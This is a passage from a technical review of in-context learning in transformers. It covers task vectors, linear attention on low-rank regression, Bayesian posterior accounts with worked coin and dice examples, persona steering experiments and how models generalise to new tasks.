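They also replaced the demonstrations' labels with random words and compared the resulting hidden states with the originals. The cosine similarity was 0.77 inside the subspace, 0.63 for the whole hidden state and 0.47 outside the subspace. Tang and colleagues interpret this as robustness to noise, but the similarity of 0.77 more likely comes from things that both prompts share, such as the query. The regression model learns from the labels, so if they are random, its estimate of β should have almost nothing in common with the original.

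### What trained attention computes

Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025) study a trained model on almost the same family of tasks in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*. The model has one layer of linear attention, the simplified kind that Dong and colleagues also analysed. Takanami and colleagues derived its behaviour for very large d, r and n using the replica method, a statistical physics technique with a non-rigorous step, and confirmed the results in simulations.

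For the main part of its prediction, the trained model in effect averages y_i x_i over the demonstrations, then projects the result onto the subspace that the training tasks share. The average is a rough estimate of w because the inputs are random and uncorrelated. The model learns the projection during training, whereas ridge regression has no such step. The prediction also includes two noise terms, one that depends on the particular tasks in the training data and another that grows with the part of the estimate outside the subspace.

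With noiseless outputs, long training prompts and plentiful training data, the squared error on a new task from the same subspace is approximately

r/n

on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. If r is 50, the error is 0.5 after 100 demonstrations and 0.1 after 500. The number of coordinates d does not appear, so most of Tang and colleagues' conclusion about dimension carries over to this trained model.

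The algorithm is cruder than regression, however. Ridge regression on the 50 relevant coordinates would be almost exact after 50 noiseless demonstrations, whereas the trained model still has an error of 1. Even when every output is exact, the average of y_i x_i varies with the choice of inputs. In one dimension, it equals w times the average of x_i², which is only approximately constant. With fewer than 50 demonstrations, the model does worse than always predicting zero. It applies the same learned weights at every prompt length, so it cannot give the prior more weight when there are few demonstrations. Linear attention therefore fits the averaging account better than the Bayesian one.

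The r/n rule also requires at least r distinct training tasks. If 20 training tasks come from a 30-dimensional subspace, they span only 20 of its dimensions. More demonstrations cannot supply the missing directions, so the error on new tasks cannot fall below one-third, even with unlimited training data. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for linear attention, where the prompt's examples affect the prediction only through the average of y_i x_i. Their model generalizes to tasks anywhere in the span of its training subspaces, but its error grows as a task tilts out of that span.

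More demonstrations can also increase one source of error. When Takanami and colleagues lengthened training and test prompts together, the noise tied to particular training tasks increased for new tasks, while the other errors shrank. They attribute the increase to overfitting.

They also trained a one-layer model with ordinary softmax attention. Its error on tasks from the shared subspace fell as r decreased, as in the linear model, but without a sharp transition where the number of training tasks equals r.

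In *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a deeper transformer, a GPT-2 model, on tasks whose output is a cubic polynomial of β·x, with β always in the same eight-dimensional subspace. Doubling the number of input coordinates from 16 to 32 hardly changed how many demonstrations the transformer needed. Kernel regression and a small neural network, which learned from the prompt alone, needed more demonstrations than the transformer, and the number they needed grew with the number of coordinates.

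In their theorem for a simpler transformer, the number of training tasks must grow with a power of d, but the prompt length needs to grow only with a power of r. The exponent on r depends on the degree of the polynomial, so even a small subspace can require a long prompt.

All of these models assume a smooth range of possible tasks, but a language model's training tasks probably form clusters. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) uses a prior with several normal distributions, one per group of tasks. Demonstrations shift the estimate within each group and change the probability of each group. The change in group probabilities has the larger effect in short prompts, and a few demonstrations can raise the probability of the wrong group. The error then rises before it falls as demonstrations are added. Lin and Lee suggest this explains the same pattern in some experiments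 with large language models.

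## Do task vectors track a Bayesian posterior over known tasks?

A model trained on only a few tasks can keep a probability for each one, rather than estimate the current task from scratch. It can update these probabilities with every demonstration, and the updated probabilities are the posterior. In small transformers trained on three tasks, the position of the hidden state among the task vectors closely matches the exact posterior. In large language models, the hidden state moves in the expected direction, but the correct posterior is unknown, and other accounts would explain much of the same evidence.

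### Two coins

Suppose that coin A lands heads 70% of the time and coin B 30% of the time. Someone picks one of them at random and tosses it repeatedly. The odds that it is A start at 1 to 1. Each head multiplies them by 7/3 and each tail by 3/7, so in logarithms a head adds 0.847 and a tail subtracts 0.847. If the coin is A, the log-odds grow on average by

0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339

per toss. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). At the expected log-odds, the posterior for A is therefore 0.58 after one toss, 0.84 after five and 0.97 after ten.

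Now let a model's hidden state be a shared mean plus the two task vectors, weighted by the posterior p for coin A:

h = s + pθ_A + (1 − p)θ_B

Two centred task vectors are always opposites, so this equals s + (2p − 1)θ_A. Before the first toss, p is 1/2, the task vectors cancel and every state equals s. Let s have a squared length of 1 and each task vector a squared length of 4, with s perpendicular to both. The cosine similarity between a state from coin A and one from coin B is then

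(1 − 4(2p − 1)²) / (1 + 4(2p − 1)²)

The averaging model of the last section works differently. Let each head contribute a vector v and each tail −v, and let the state be s plus the average contribution. For coin A, the expected average is 0.4v. If v has length 5, this has the same length as θ_A, but it has that length from the first toss onward. More tosses only reduce the scatter around it. Leaving out the scatter, the two accounts predict:

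| Tosses | Posterior for the right coin | Similarity between coins, posterior | Similarity between coins, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | −0.31 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 0.97 | −0.56 | −0.60 |

To account for scatter among real sequences, we can divide the expected inner product by the expected squared length. This gives 0.55, −0.02 and −0.29 for the posterior account, and −0.12, −0.33 and −0.42 for averaging. Both series fall, so a falling similarity between tasks does not always rule out averaging. But noise can only shrink a similarity toward zero, so it cannot explain why opposite tasks would look alike in short prompts. The posterior account can, because a posterior that has barely moved from the prior makes all prompts look alike.

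The accounts also differ in how a task's mean vector and the scatter around it change as demonstrations accumulate. Under averaging, the mean stays fixed and the scatter shrinks from the start. Under the posterior account, the mean moves outward from the shared centre, and the scatter is zero before the first toss, then grows and later shrinks. The variance along the task direction is 0.54 after one toss, 1.00 after five and 0.79 after ten, and it falls further once the tosses identify the coin in nearly every sequence.

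Averaging and Bayesian updating differ most clearly when the evidence is mixed. Six heads in 10 tosses and 60 heads in 100 have the same average, so averaging puts both halfway between s and θ_A. The posterior for A is 0.84 after the 10 tosses and above 0.9999 after the 100, because the surplus of heads over tails grows from 2 to 20.

The results described earlier are mixed. When Tang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B more demonstrations, the vectors for "official language" clustered more tightly around a fairly stable centre, as expected from averaging, but the centre for "created in" moved considerably.

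Wrong labels provide another test. In Lin and Lee's mixture model, each group of tasks has its own typical inputs, so the inputs alone can reveal the group. A few demonstrations with random labels may therefore be enough for the model to retrieve a familiar task and answer well. With many, the estimate within the group starts to fit the bad labels and the error rises. Lin and Lee report this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. If the model averaged the input–label pairs instead, the first few demonstrations would be expected to do harm.

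### Four properties of hidden states

Yan and colleagues turn the posterior account into conditions that researchers can check. Let z be the latent task, s_t the token at position t, h_t the hidden state there and μ_t its average over all tasks. They define the vector for task k as a limit for long contexts:

θ_k = lim (E[h_t | z = k] − μ_t) as t → ∞

The averages over late positions described earlier are estimates of this limit. The four properties are:

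1. *Stability.* In a long context, the task and the current token determine the hidden state, so the difference h_t − E[h_t | z, s_t] shrinks to zero.
2. *Separation.* The task and the token contribute separate vectors: h_t ≈ μ_t + θ_z + ν_{s_t}.
3. *Interpolation.* In a shorter context, the state contains a mixture of task vectors: h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν_{s_t}, where the weights β_{t,k} are not negative and add up to 1.
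4. *Posterior alignment.* The weights are the posterior: β_{t,k} ≈ P(z = k | s_1, …, s_t).

Posterior alignment is the strongest property because it implies interpolation and, once the posterior concentrates on the true task, stability and separation. For three tasks, interpolation means that the task part of the state lies inside the triangle whose corners are the task vectors. It starts near the middle and moves toward one corner.

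A state of this kind would be easy for later layers to use. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer blocks can turn it into the best possible prediction, under conditions such as linear independence of the task and token vectors. In their construction, one MLP unit for each pair of task i and token a computes

max(0, β_i + [s_t = a] − 1)

where the bracket is 1 if the current token is a and 0 otherwise. The unit's value is β_i when its token is present and 0 when it is not. Its outgoing weights store the next-token probabilities for task i after token a. Adding up the units therefore mixes the tasks' predictions in proportion to the posterior. Three tasks and six tokens need only 18 such units. The next block takes logarithms, because the model's final step exponentiates its scores. The proof establishes that a transformer can compute the Bayesian prediction this way, not that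 a trained one does.

### Tests with three known tasks

Yan and colleagues trained separate small transformers on three biased dice, three Markov chains with six symbols, and three noisy linear regressions with six weights each. They knew every task exactly, so they could compute the correct posterior at each position. For the dice, it is

P(z = k | s_1, …, s_t) = Π_τ p_k(s_τ) / Σ_j Π_τ p_j(s_τ)

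where p_k(s) is the probability of face s on die k. This is the coin calculation with six outcomes and three candidates.

The table gives the range across the reported layers, as a percentage of variance at the end of the sequence, and the effect of steering the state to a random point in the triangle. For dice and Markov chains, the error is the KL divergence from the correct prediction for that mixture of tasks. For regression, it is the root-mean-square error.

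| | Dice | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained by task and token | 0.4–2.5 | 4.0–8.4 | 0.5–7.1 |
| Interaction, as a share of explained variance | 0.3–1.3 | under 0.1–11.7 | under 0.1–51.2 |
| Error before steering | 0.11 | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| Error after steering | 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

Stability holds in all three models. Separation holds except in the late layers of the regression and Markov models, where the state increasingly encodes the prediction itself. Interpolation fits well in most layers and positions, with R² close to 1, but R² levels off at 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers of the Markov model.

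A high R² for interpolation is weaker evidence than it looks. In a middle layer of the Markov model, Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis with random vectors of the same length, keeping the shared mean and the token vectors. They also recovered the task vectors without task labels, by removing the effect of the current token, running PCA and clustering the result:

| Vectors | Interpolation R² | R² for predicting the posterior | Same most likely task (%) | KL after steering |
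|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task averages | 0.90 | 0.98 | 100 | 0.062 |
| Clusters found without labels | 0.90 | 0.98 | 100 | 0.063 |
| Random vectors | 0.58 | 0.16 | 72 | 0.223 |

Random vectors reach an R² of 0.58 for interpolation, but they predict the posterior poorly and hardly steer the model. The agreement with the posterior is therefore the most informative of these results. It covers positions where the model has seen little evidence as well as those where the answer is clear. A plain average would be unlikely to match it, because the posterior depends on the number of tokens the model has seen as well as their proportions. Fitting an averaging model to the same states would allow a direct comparison.

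Three task vectors always lie in a plane once they are centred, so only the position within it is informative. Steering works poorly when the vectors are assigned to the wrong tasks, as described earlier, and smaller errors of position also make it worse. Rotating the three vectors within the plane before steering raised the KL divergence from 0.062 to 0.075 for a 30° rotation and to 0.112 for 60°.

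The model also uses mixtures, not just the most likely task. Steering to the most likely task gave an average divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the intended mixture. The difference is modest because many random mixtures lie close to a corner, where the two targets are nearly the same.

These results are strong, but the models had to memorize only three tasks. Training on many tasks can lead a model to use other directions as well.

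### Word tasks in twelve language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks such as antonyms and translation into French. For each model, they chose the layer where the task vectors best accounted for new prompts, which was between 41% and 71% of the way through the network. At that layer, the space of the 12 task vectors explained 51 to 70% of the variation.

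They then expressed each hidden state as a mixture of five task vectors and checked whether the right task had the largest weight. After one demonstration, it did for 18 to 32% of prompts, close to the 20% expected by chance. This rose to at least 97% after four demonstrations and 100% after 20, when the weight on the right task averaged 0.94 to 0.96.

Weights near 1 are expected after 20 demonstrations, because the task vectors are themselves averages over 20-shot prompts. The early part of the curve is unexpected under both plain averaging and Bayesian inference. Plain averaging should already give the right task the largest average weight after one demonstration, and a good Bayesian observer could often recognize antonyms from "hot: cold" alone. Perhaps the models need a few demonstrations to recognize the format of the prompt, and until then their states do not resemble those from longer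 prompts.

Gemma 3 4B's task vectors also explain 38% of the variation for ordinary prose, compared with at most 5% in the other models, so its explained variance of 70% is weaker evidence about the tasks.

### One hundred and twenty-eight statements

A persona can also serve as the latent task. Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a list of first-person statements that fit one of three personas (psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness), followed by "Another statement about myself:". They built a vector for each persona from other statements and fitted the hidden state at layer 6 as a mixture of the three, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. With psychopathic statements, they found:

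| Statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The method nearly fixes both ends of this curve. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the weights must be equal. With 128, the prompts are as long as those used to build the persona vectors, so a weight near 1 mainly shows that different statements from the same persona lead to similar states. The evidence for gradual updating is the steady rise in between. But the low R² values mean that, with 16 or fewer statements, at least 84% of the variation between prompts lies outside the plane of the three vectors.

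If the weights are probabilities, the model updates very cautiously. The first statement raises the odds of psychopathy against the other two from 0.50 to about 0.67. If each later statement raised the odds by the same factor, they would reach tens of millions to one after 64 statements. The weights in the table give odds of only 2.7 to 1. An observer who knew that statements from one persona partly repeat each other would also update more slowly, but how much more slowly is hard to say.

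Prompts that mix two personas seem to offer the test that the coins suggested. Yan and colleagues varied the share of psychopathic statements in lists of 32, with the rest about interest in science. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with this share (correlation 0.985), which they take as evidence that the model represents intermediate beliefs. At first sight it looks more like averaging, because a posterior over which single persona wrote the list should swing sharply toward the majority.

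But at this length, the two accounts predict nearly the same result. The weights after 16 and 64 statements put the odds of psychopathy over interest in science at about 3 to 1 and 7 to 1, so suppose they are 4 to 1 after 32. If three-quarters of the statements are psychopathic, half of the evidence cancels and the posterior odds fall to 2 to 1, which is a 0.67 probability of psychopathy. Linear interpolation between the two pure prompts gives 0.65. If a pure prompt produced odds of 10,000 to 1, the posterior for the same mixture would be 0.99, while interpolation would give 0.75. Mixed prompts with several hundred statements could therefore distinguish the accounts.

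Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational. They did not steer these models with the persona vectors, and no one can compute the exact posterior that the weights should match.

### What the answers reveal

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, infer beliefs from answers instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 examples answered in line with a persona such as narcissism. They also added a steering vector at layer 12, computed as the difference between average activations for answers that match the persona and answers that don't. Their formula for the log-odds of a matching answer is

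b + γN^(1−α) + am

where b is the model's initial preference, N the number of examples and m the strength of steering. The constants γ and a measure how much examples and steering count. For an ideal observer with equally informative, independent examples, α is 0 and the evidence grows in proportion to N. A positive α makes each new example count for less.

Suppose that b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The examples then offset the initial preference at N = 16, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this number to 4. The probability of a matching answer follows an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α), rising fastest near 50%.

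Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to each persona and predicted the answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions' correlation with the model's probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas, and the predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed fewer examples. The formula also worked for sentiment classification with permuted labels, with a correlation of 0.96.

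Evidence that accumulates in log-odds explains these curves well, and plain averaging does not predict them. But the slowdown from α is based on earlier observations of how models improve with context, not derived from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, but the three terms are added together, so treating steering as extra evidence would also fit the data. They also fitted averages over 100 prompts, which could rise smoothly even if the model's answers switched abruptly at a different point in each prompt. Beyond a certain steering strength, the answers drift back toward chance.

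Yan and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement using the same question format with five personas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the weight on the right persona correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of a matching answer. Any two quantities that rise with the number of examples will correlate, so comparing them across prompts with the same number of examples would be more convincing.

### A case with a known posterior

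Researchers can compute an exact posterior for a pretrained model if they generate the data themselves. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) does this with hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects each token. For example, a person might occasionally switch between coins A and B without saying so. To predict the next toss, an observer needs the current probability that each coin is in use.

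They gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. They then trained linear probes to read the exact posterior over each process's unseen states from the model's hidden state, using positions after the first 15,000 letters, when predictions had stabilized. At the best layers, R² on positions left out of training was 0.83 to 0.99, while probes for shuffled posteriors scored very low. Changing the hidden state along the probe's directions to encode the correct posterior left the predictions about as good as usual, but inserting an unrelated posterior made them much worse.

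Pretrained models can therefore represent something close to a posterior in linear form and use it. But this posterior is over the current state of one process, after thousands of letters to learn it from, rather than over which of several known tasks a few demonstrations illustrate. The models' predictions are also imperfect. In four main examples, a predictor that used only the last 4 to 11 letters would have matched the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B.

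Weighted sums of fixed vectors may also be too simple for tasks that vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 infers a distribution of numbers from about 100 samples, and its activations for different distributions lie on curved surfaces. When the samples switch to another distribution, the model's predicted mean adapts quickly, but its predicted spread widens and takes about 300 tokens to return to the correct value.

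### Brackets that the model has to remember

The four properties assume that the model can summarize a long context as a task and a current token. Yan and colleagues built a setting where this assumption fails. Each latent task is a balanced string of 20 brackets (a shorter example is "(()())"). The model reads a long sequence of random digits, with the brackets placed in order at random positions.

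Predicting the next bracket requires both the string's identity and the number of brackets that have already appeared. Before the model has identified the string, it must use the full sequence of brackets so far to determine which training strings are still possible. The last few tokens may all be digits, so they cannot supply either the count or the sequence.

The model evidently stores the full series of brackets, not just a natural short summary such as the number still open. That number leaves 58 to 84% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full series leaves only 2 to 4%. After seven brackets, a probe identified with 98.6% accuracy which of 35 possible series the model had read.

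The model can still make Bayesian predictions, because the series of brackets determines which strings remain possible, and therefore the posterior. But a known task need not have one fixed vector to which the model only has to add the current token.

The failure on brackets occurs because no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. A longer memory alone does not cause it. Yan and colleagues trained models on Markov chains in which each token depends on the previous five. The task and the current token left 77% of the variation unexplained, but the task and the last five tokens left only 2%. Similar analyses worked for chains that depend on up to ten tokens. Ordinary tasks with several parts, such as extracting a car's colour, city and model, may pose the same difficulty as brackets, because a language model must also keep track of which parts it has already written.

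## How does training create task vectors, and what happens with new tasks?

Training rewards a transformer only for good predictions, so a task vector should form only when separating the tasks improves its predictions. Experiments with small transformers mostly support this. They also show that a model can handle tasks it never trained on, but mainly by using different directions from those that encode its known tasks.

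### Four blocks of weights

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems. Each input is a list of 16 numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The 16 weights fall into four fixed blocks of four, and in any one prompt only one block has nonzero weights. The latent task is which block is nonzero, while the weights inside it are new in every prompt.

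A model that has learned the block structure needs fewer demonstrations. Without noise, any block can fit four demonstrations perfectly because it has four adjustable weights, but a fifth demonstration normally rules out the wrong blocks. A model that treats all 16 weights as unknown may need 16 demonstrations.

Training passed through three stages:

1. The hidden states for all four blocks overlap in layer 5, and the model's predictions resemble a regression on all 16 coordinates that favours solutions with few nonzero weights.
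2. At about epoch 10, one block separates from the others and its error drops abruptly. The model begins to solve this block's problems as a regression with four weights.
3. At about epoch 40, the other three blocks separate as well, and the model treats every block this way.

The blocks are equally difficult, so chance probably determines which one separates first.

Han and colleagues tested whether later layers use this separation by replacing the layer-5 activations for one block with the average activations for another. Such an average identifies the block but not the weights of any particular prompt. In the second stage, swaps among the three overlapping blocks had little effect, while swaps between these blocks and the separated one raised the error sharply. By the end of training, every swap to a wrong block raised the error, and inserting the average for the right block improved the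 predictions.

The model therefore learns to encode the block and to apply the matching rule at about the same time. This is plausible under gradient descent, because separating the blocks doesn't help until later layers treat them differently, and later layers can't do that until the blocks are separated. Three snapshots are too few to tell whether one ability develops slightly before the other.

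A transformer can perform well without forming a separate vector for each task. When the blocks shared some coordinates, their hidden states still overlapped at the end of training. In another experiment, a transformer learned linear, sparse linear and "leaky ReLU" regression (which bends the output at zero), and the hidden states for the three tasks overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that these tasks relied on many of the same heads, whereas the four blocks relied on different ones. If one procedure solves several tasks, training puts little pressure on the model to represent them separately.

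### Does better encoding mean better answers?

Han and colleagues then examined pretrained models on two sets of tasks. In one, the model must find the first word of a given class, such as a noun or verb, in a sentence. In the other, it must apply an unstated logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to two five-digit binary numbers. They measured separation between tasks by "task decodability", the share of prompts whose task matches the most common task among the ten nearest hidden states.

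In Llama 3.1 8B, more demonstrations separated some tasks much better than others. With ten demonstrations, the prompts for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed clear clusters, but those for XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions still overlapped with control prompts that had random answers. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, both in this model and in Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Gemma 2. Decodability and accuracy also rose together gradually across published checkpoints from OLMo 7B's pretraining.

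These correlations could arise because both quantities are high for tasks that are common in training text. Changing the model or the prompt is a better test. The table gives average decodability and accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B with four demonstrations:

| Change | Word classes: decodability | Word classes: accuracy (%) | Logic: decodability | Logic: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 26.2 |
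| Fine-tuning the first 10 layers | 0.95 | 69.4 | 0.85 | 90.2 |
| Fine-tuning the last 10 layers | 0.68 | 33.9 | 0.43 | 66.3 |
| A more informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4 | 0.90 | 57.2 |

Fine-tuning the early layers helps most, which fits the idea that they encode the task. But clear encoding is not enough for high accuracy, since the more informative prompt produces slightly higher decodability and leaves accuracy 33 to 35 points lower. Poor encoding does not strictly limit accuracy either. Fine-tuning the last ten layers adds 40 points on logic, although these layers come too late to affect the encoding. Fine-tuning the early layers may also improve more than the encoding, since it changes all the input to the later layers.

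### Running a model from its vector alone

Even if tasks form separate clusters, one vector may not be able to replace the demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tests this in a three-layer transformer trained on linear regression with six weights and up to 63 demonstrations. Liu Yang and colleagues copied the hidden state at one output into a placeholder at the start of a new prompt that contained only a query. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random prediction. A usable vector had formed even though the training objective had no term for one, but the model did somewhat better with the demonstrations.

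One attention head in the second layer suggests how the vector forms. Each output position attends mostly to itself and to the previous output, which would let the model update its estimate one demonstration at a time. The next input then attends to the latest output, which holds the estimate. At the end of this layer, hidden states start to cluster by weight, but the clusters overlap considerably.

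Whether such a vector forms depends on several choices:

- **Depth.** The vector was clearest in models with three to five layers and problems with four to seven weights. In an eight-layer model, running from the vector was hardly better than guessing. Deeper models may spread the estimate over several layers or compute the answer without first forming one.
- **Context length.** The vector was clearest at about the point where the error with demonstrations levelled off. With five weights and four layers, this was around the fourth demonstration. After that, the vector became less useful while the model's ordinary predictions remained good.
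- **Input format.** The vector appeared when inputs and outputs alternated directly. When the researchers put an extra token between them, like the arrow in "Apple → Red", they found no task encoding.

The effect of context length is an exception to the pattern that more demonstrations sharpen the task vector. The model can estimate the task well without storing the estimate in one place. The result for the arrow also differs from that of Dong and colleagues, whose linear transformers did combine the demonstrations at the arrow. Liu Yang and colleagues suggest that an arrow has a meaning for a pretrained language model, while a model trained from scratch on a fixed format doesn't need it.

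They also added a term to the training loss that forces a vector to form at a chosen layer:

Σ_i [ ℓ(M(P_i), y_{i+1}) + ℓ(M(z, x_test; τ_i), y_test) ]

The first term is the usual error in predicting the next output from the prompt P_i, which contains i demonstrations. The second is the error when the model receives only a placeholder z and a test input, with the hidden state τ_i from the chosen layer copied into the placeholder. τ_i can lower this second error only if it encodes the task in a form that later layers can use.

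In eight-layer models, this made performance with the vector nearly as good as performance with demonstrations, as long as the chosen layer was not among the first. Ordinary in-context learning was about as good as before. The models also did better on some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the task changed after a few demonstrations. A compact vector may make it easier to discard outdated evidence, but the extra term also gives the model more practice, which may explain part of the improvement.

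### From retrieving tasks to learning them

A posterior over known tasks is of limited use when the task is new. Suppose three known dice show a six 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and a new die shows it 50% of the time. Any mixture of the known dice puts the probability of a six at 30% or less, while a model that counts how often each face has appeared can approach 50%.

Yan and colleagues, who found that hidden states track the posterior in models trained on three tasks, also varied the number of training tasks. Three major tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. For dice, Markov chains and regressions, they compared the model's predictions with those of two ideal predictors. One retrieves from the training tasks by computing a posterior over them. The other learns the task from the current sequence alone, for example by counting which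 symbol follows which.

The table shows the results for Markov chains. The score is the logarithm of the model's KL divergence from the retrieving predictor divided by its divergence from the learning predictor, so a negative score means that the model is closer to retrieval:

| Minor tasks | All share 10% of the data | Each keeps the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
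| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | 0.90 | −0.56 |
| 1,024 | 2.99 | – |

In the middle column, the model switches to learning at roughly 150 minor tasks, but each task also gets less data as the number of tasks grows. In the last column, each minor task keeps the share of the data it has when there are 64 minor tasks, and the model continues to retrieve. This series cannot extend to 1,024 tasks because they would need 160% of the data. When 1,024 tasks shared 80% of the data, the model switched to learning, with a score of 1.75.

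The switch therefore depends on how often each task appears in training, not just on the number of tasks. It also depends on the model's capacity, since widening the hidden state from 32 to 512 numbers moved the switch from about 32 minor tasks to almost 400.

The switch took fewer minor tasks when each task had more free parameters. With an alphabet of eight symbols, the switch came at about 360 minor tasks when each symbol depended on the previous one, 70 when it depended on the previous two, and 10 when it depended on the previous three. This agrees with the theorem that a small task subspace cannot support accurate predictions for a family of tasks with many independent directions.

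### Separate directions for new tasks

When Yan and colleagues trained models on few tasks, the subspace of the three major tasks explained much of the variation in the hidden states for new tasks. With 1,024 minor tasks, it explained almost none. The second result could be trivial, since random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

They therefore ran an unrestricted search for two directions in the Markov-chain model that mattered most for predicting new tasks. They measured the overlap between these directions and the task subspace as the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, and compared it with the overlap of 2,000 random subspaces, which averaged 0.016. Early in training, the overlap was 0.08 to 0.14, five to nine times the chance level. It fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 as the model learned to handle new tasks. The final directions are no closer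 to perpendicular to the task subspace than random ones would be, but training did remove the early overlap.

The known-task subspace still contains some information about a new task. The new task's position in that subspace reflects which known tasks it resembles. In the early and middle layers, the directions from which a probe can best read a new chain's transition statistics also overlap strongly with the subspace. However, the directions that most affect predictions for new tasks are nearly orthogonal to it.

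To test what each subspace does, the researchers changed the hidden state h to

h − γPh

where P is the projection onto a subspace. With γ = 1, this removes the part of h inside the subspace. They used values from 1.5 to 2.5, which reverse that part. At 2.5, a coordinate of 4 becomes −6.

The table gives the resulting increase in loss, averaged over middle layers, as a percentage of the improvement that context normally brings, so 100% means the benefit of context is gone.

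| Experiment | Task subspace: known tasks | Task subspace: new tasks | Other subspace: known tasks | Other subspace: new tasks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

Each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. Because the second intervention was also selective, the results can't be explained by known tasks simply being more fragile. For dice and Markov chains, the pattern also held when the researchers fixed the layers in advance and repeated the experiment with three new random seeds.

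Reversing part of a hidden state can do more harm than removing it, so the percentages overstate how much the model normally depends on each subspace. The random control is also weak, for the reasons given earlier. This experiment could not have found an overlap between the subspaces, because the search for the "other" subspace excluded the directions for the major tasks and the current token. The evidence that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal comes from the unrestricted search.

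A further check by Yan and colleagues makes an artifact less likely. They kept only the directions in the other subspace that simple statistics of the context could predict. For dice, the statistics were the current face and the frequencies of the faces so far, and reversing the reduced subspace did almost as much damage as reversing the whole. For Markov chains, the damage was similar only in the last two layers. In the second layer, the reduced subspace accounted for about 10%, compared with well over 100% for the whole subspace, so what the model represents there remains unclear.

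The evidence from pretrained models is much weaker. In the 12 language models described earlier, the researchers also tried odd tasks, such as doubling a word or spelling the answer backwards. In 11 of them, the subspace of the 12 ordinary tasks explained at most 12% of the variation for odd prompts, far less than for ordinary ones. In Gemma 3 4B, it explained 41%, but it explained almost as much for plain prose.

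The low percentages show that the odd tasks differ from the original 12, but not that the models handle them by a separate mechanism. An ordinary task left out of the original 12 might also fall outside their subspace, and the researchers did not report this comparison. Doubling a word also may not be new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### New tasks within the span of old ones

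A new task may not need new directions, since linear attention, as described earlier, generalizes anywhere within the span of its training tasks. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) work out the errors for linear regression tasks inside and outside this span. They use "task vectors" to mean the weights w that define each task, not activations.

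Suppose that training uses weights from a single r-dimensional subspace, and that a test uses weights from another subspace of the same size, tilted by an angle θ. With very long prompts, a trained layer of linear attention has an expected squared error of

r sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. Like the model that Takanami and colleagues studied, the layer projects its estimate of w onto the training subspace, which removes the tilted part. If all training weights lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, a test weight of (0.87, 0.5), at an angle of 30°, becomes (0.87, 0). The squared error is 0.25, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

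If training instead uses weights from both axes, but never a mixture of the two, the layer learns to project onto the whole plane. It then keeps both parts of (0.87, 0.5), and its error approaches σ² for any angle. The theorem covers any number of perpendicular subspaces, but the prompt length needed for its error guarantee grows with the number of subspaces. With noiseless outputs and five-dimensional subspaces, guaranteeing an error below a tenth of that from always predicting zero requires more than 99 demonstrations for two subspaces and more than 189 for four.

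A six-layer GPT-2 model behaved the same way. With one training subspace, its error matched the formula, and with two, the error was nearly zero at every angle. The result extended to some nonlinear functions. A model trained on multiples of three cosine waves, one wave at a time, could predict their mixtures, while a model trained on one wave could not.

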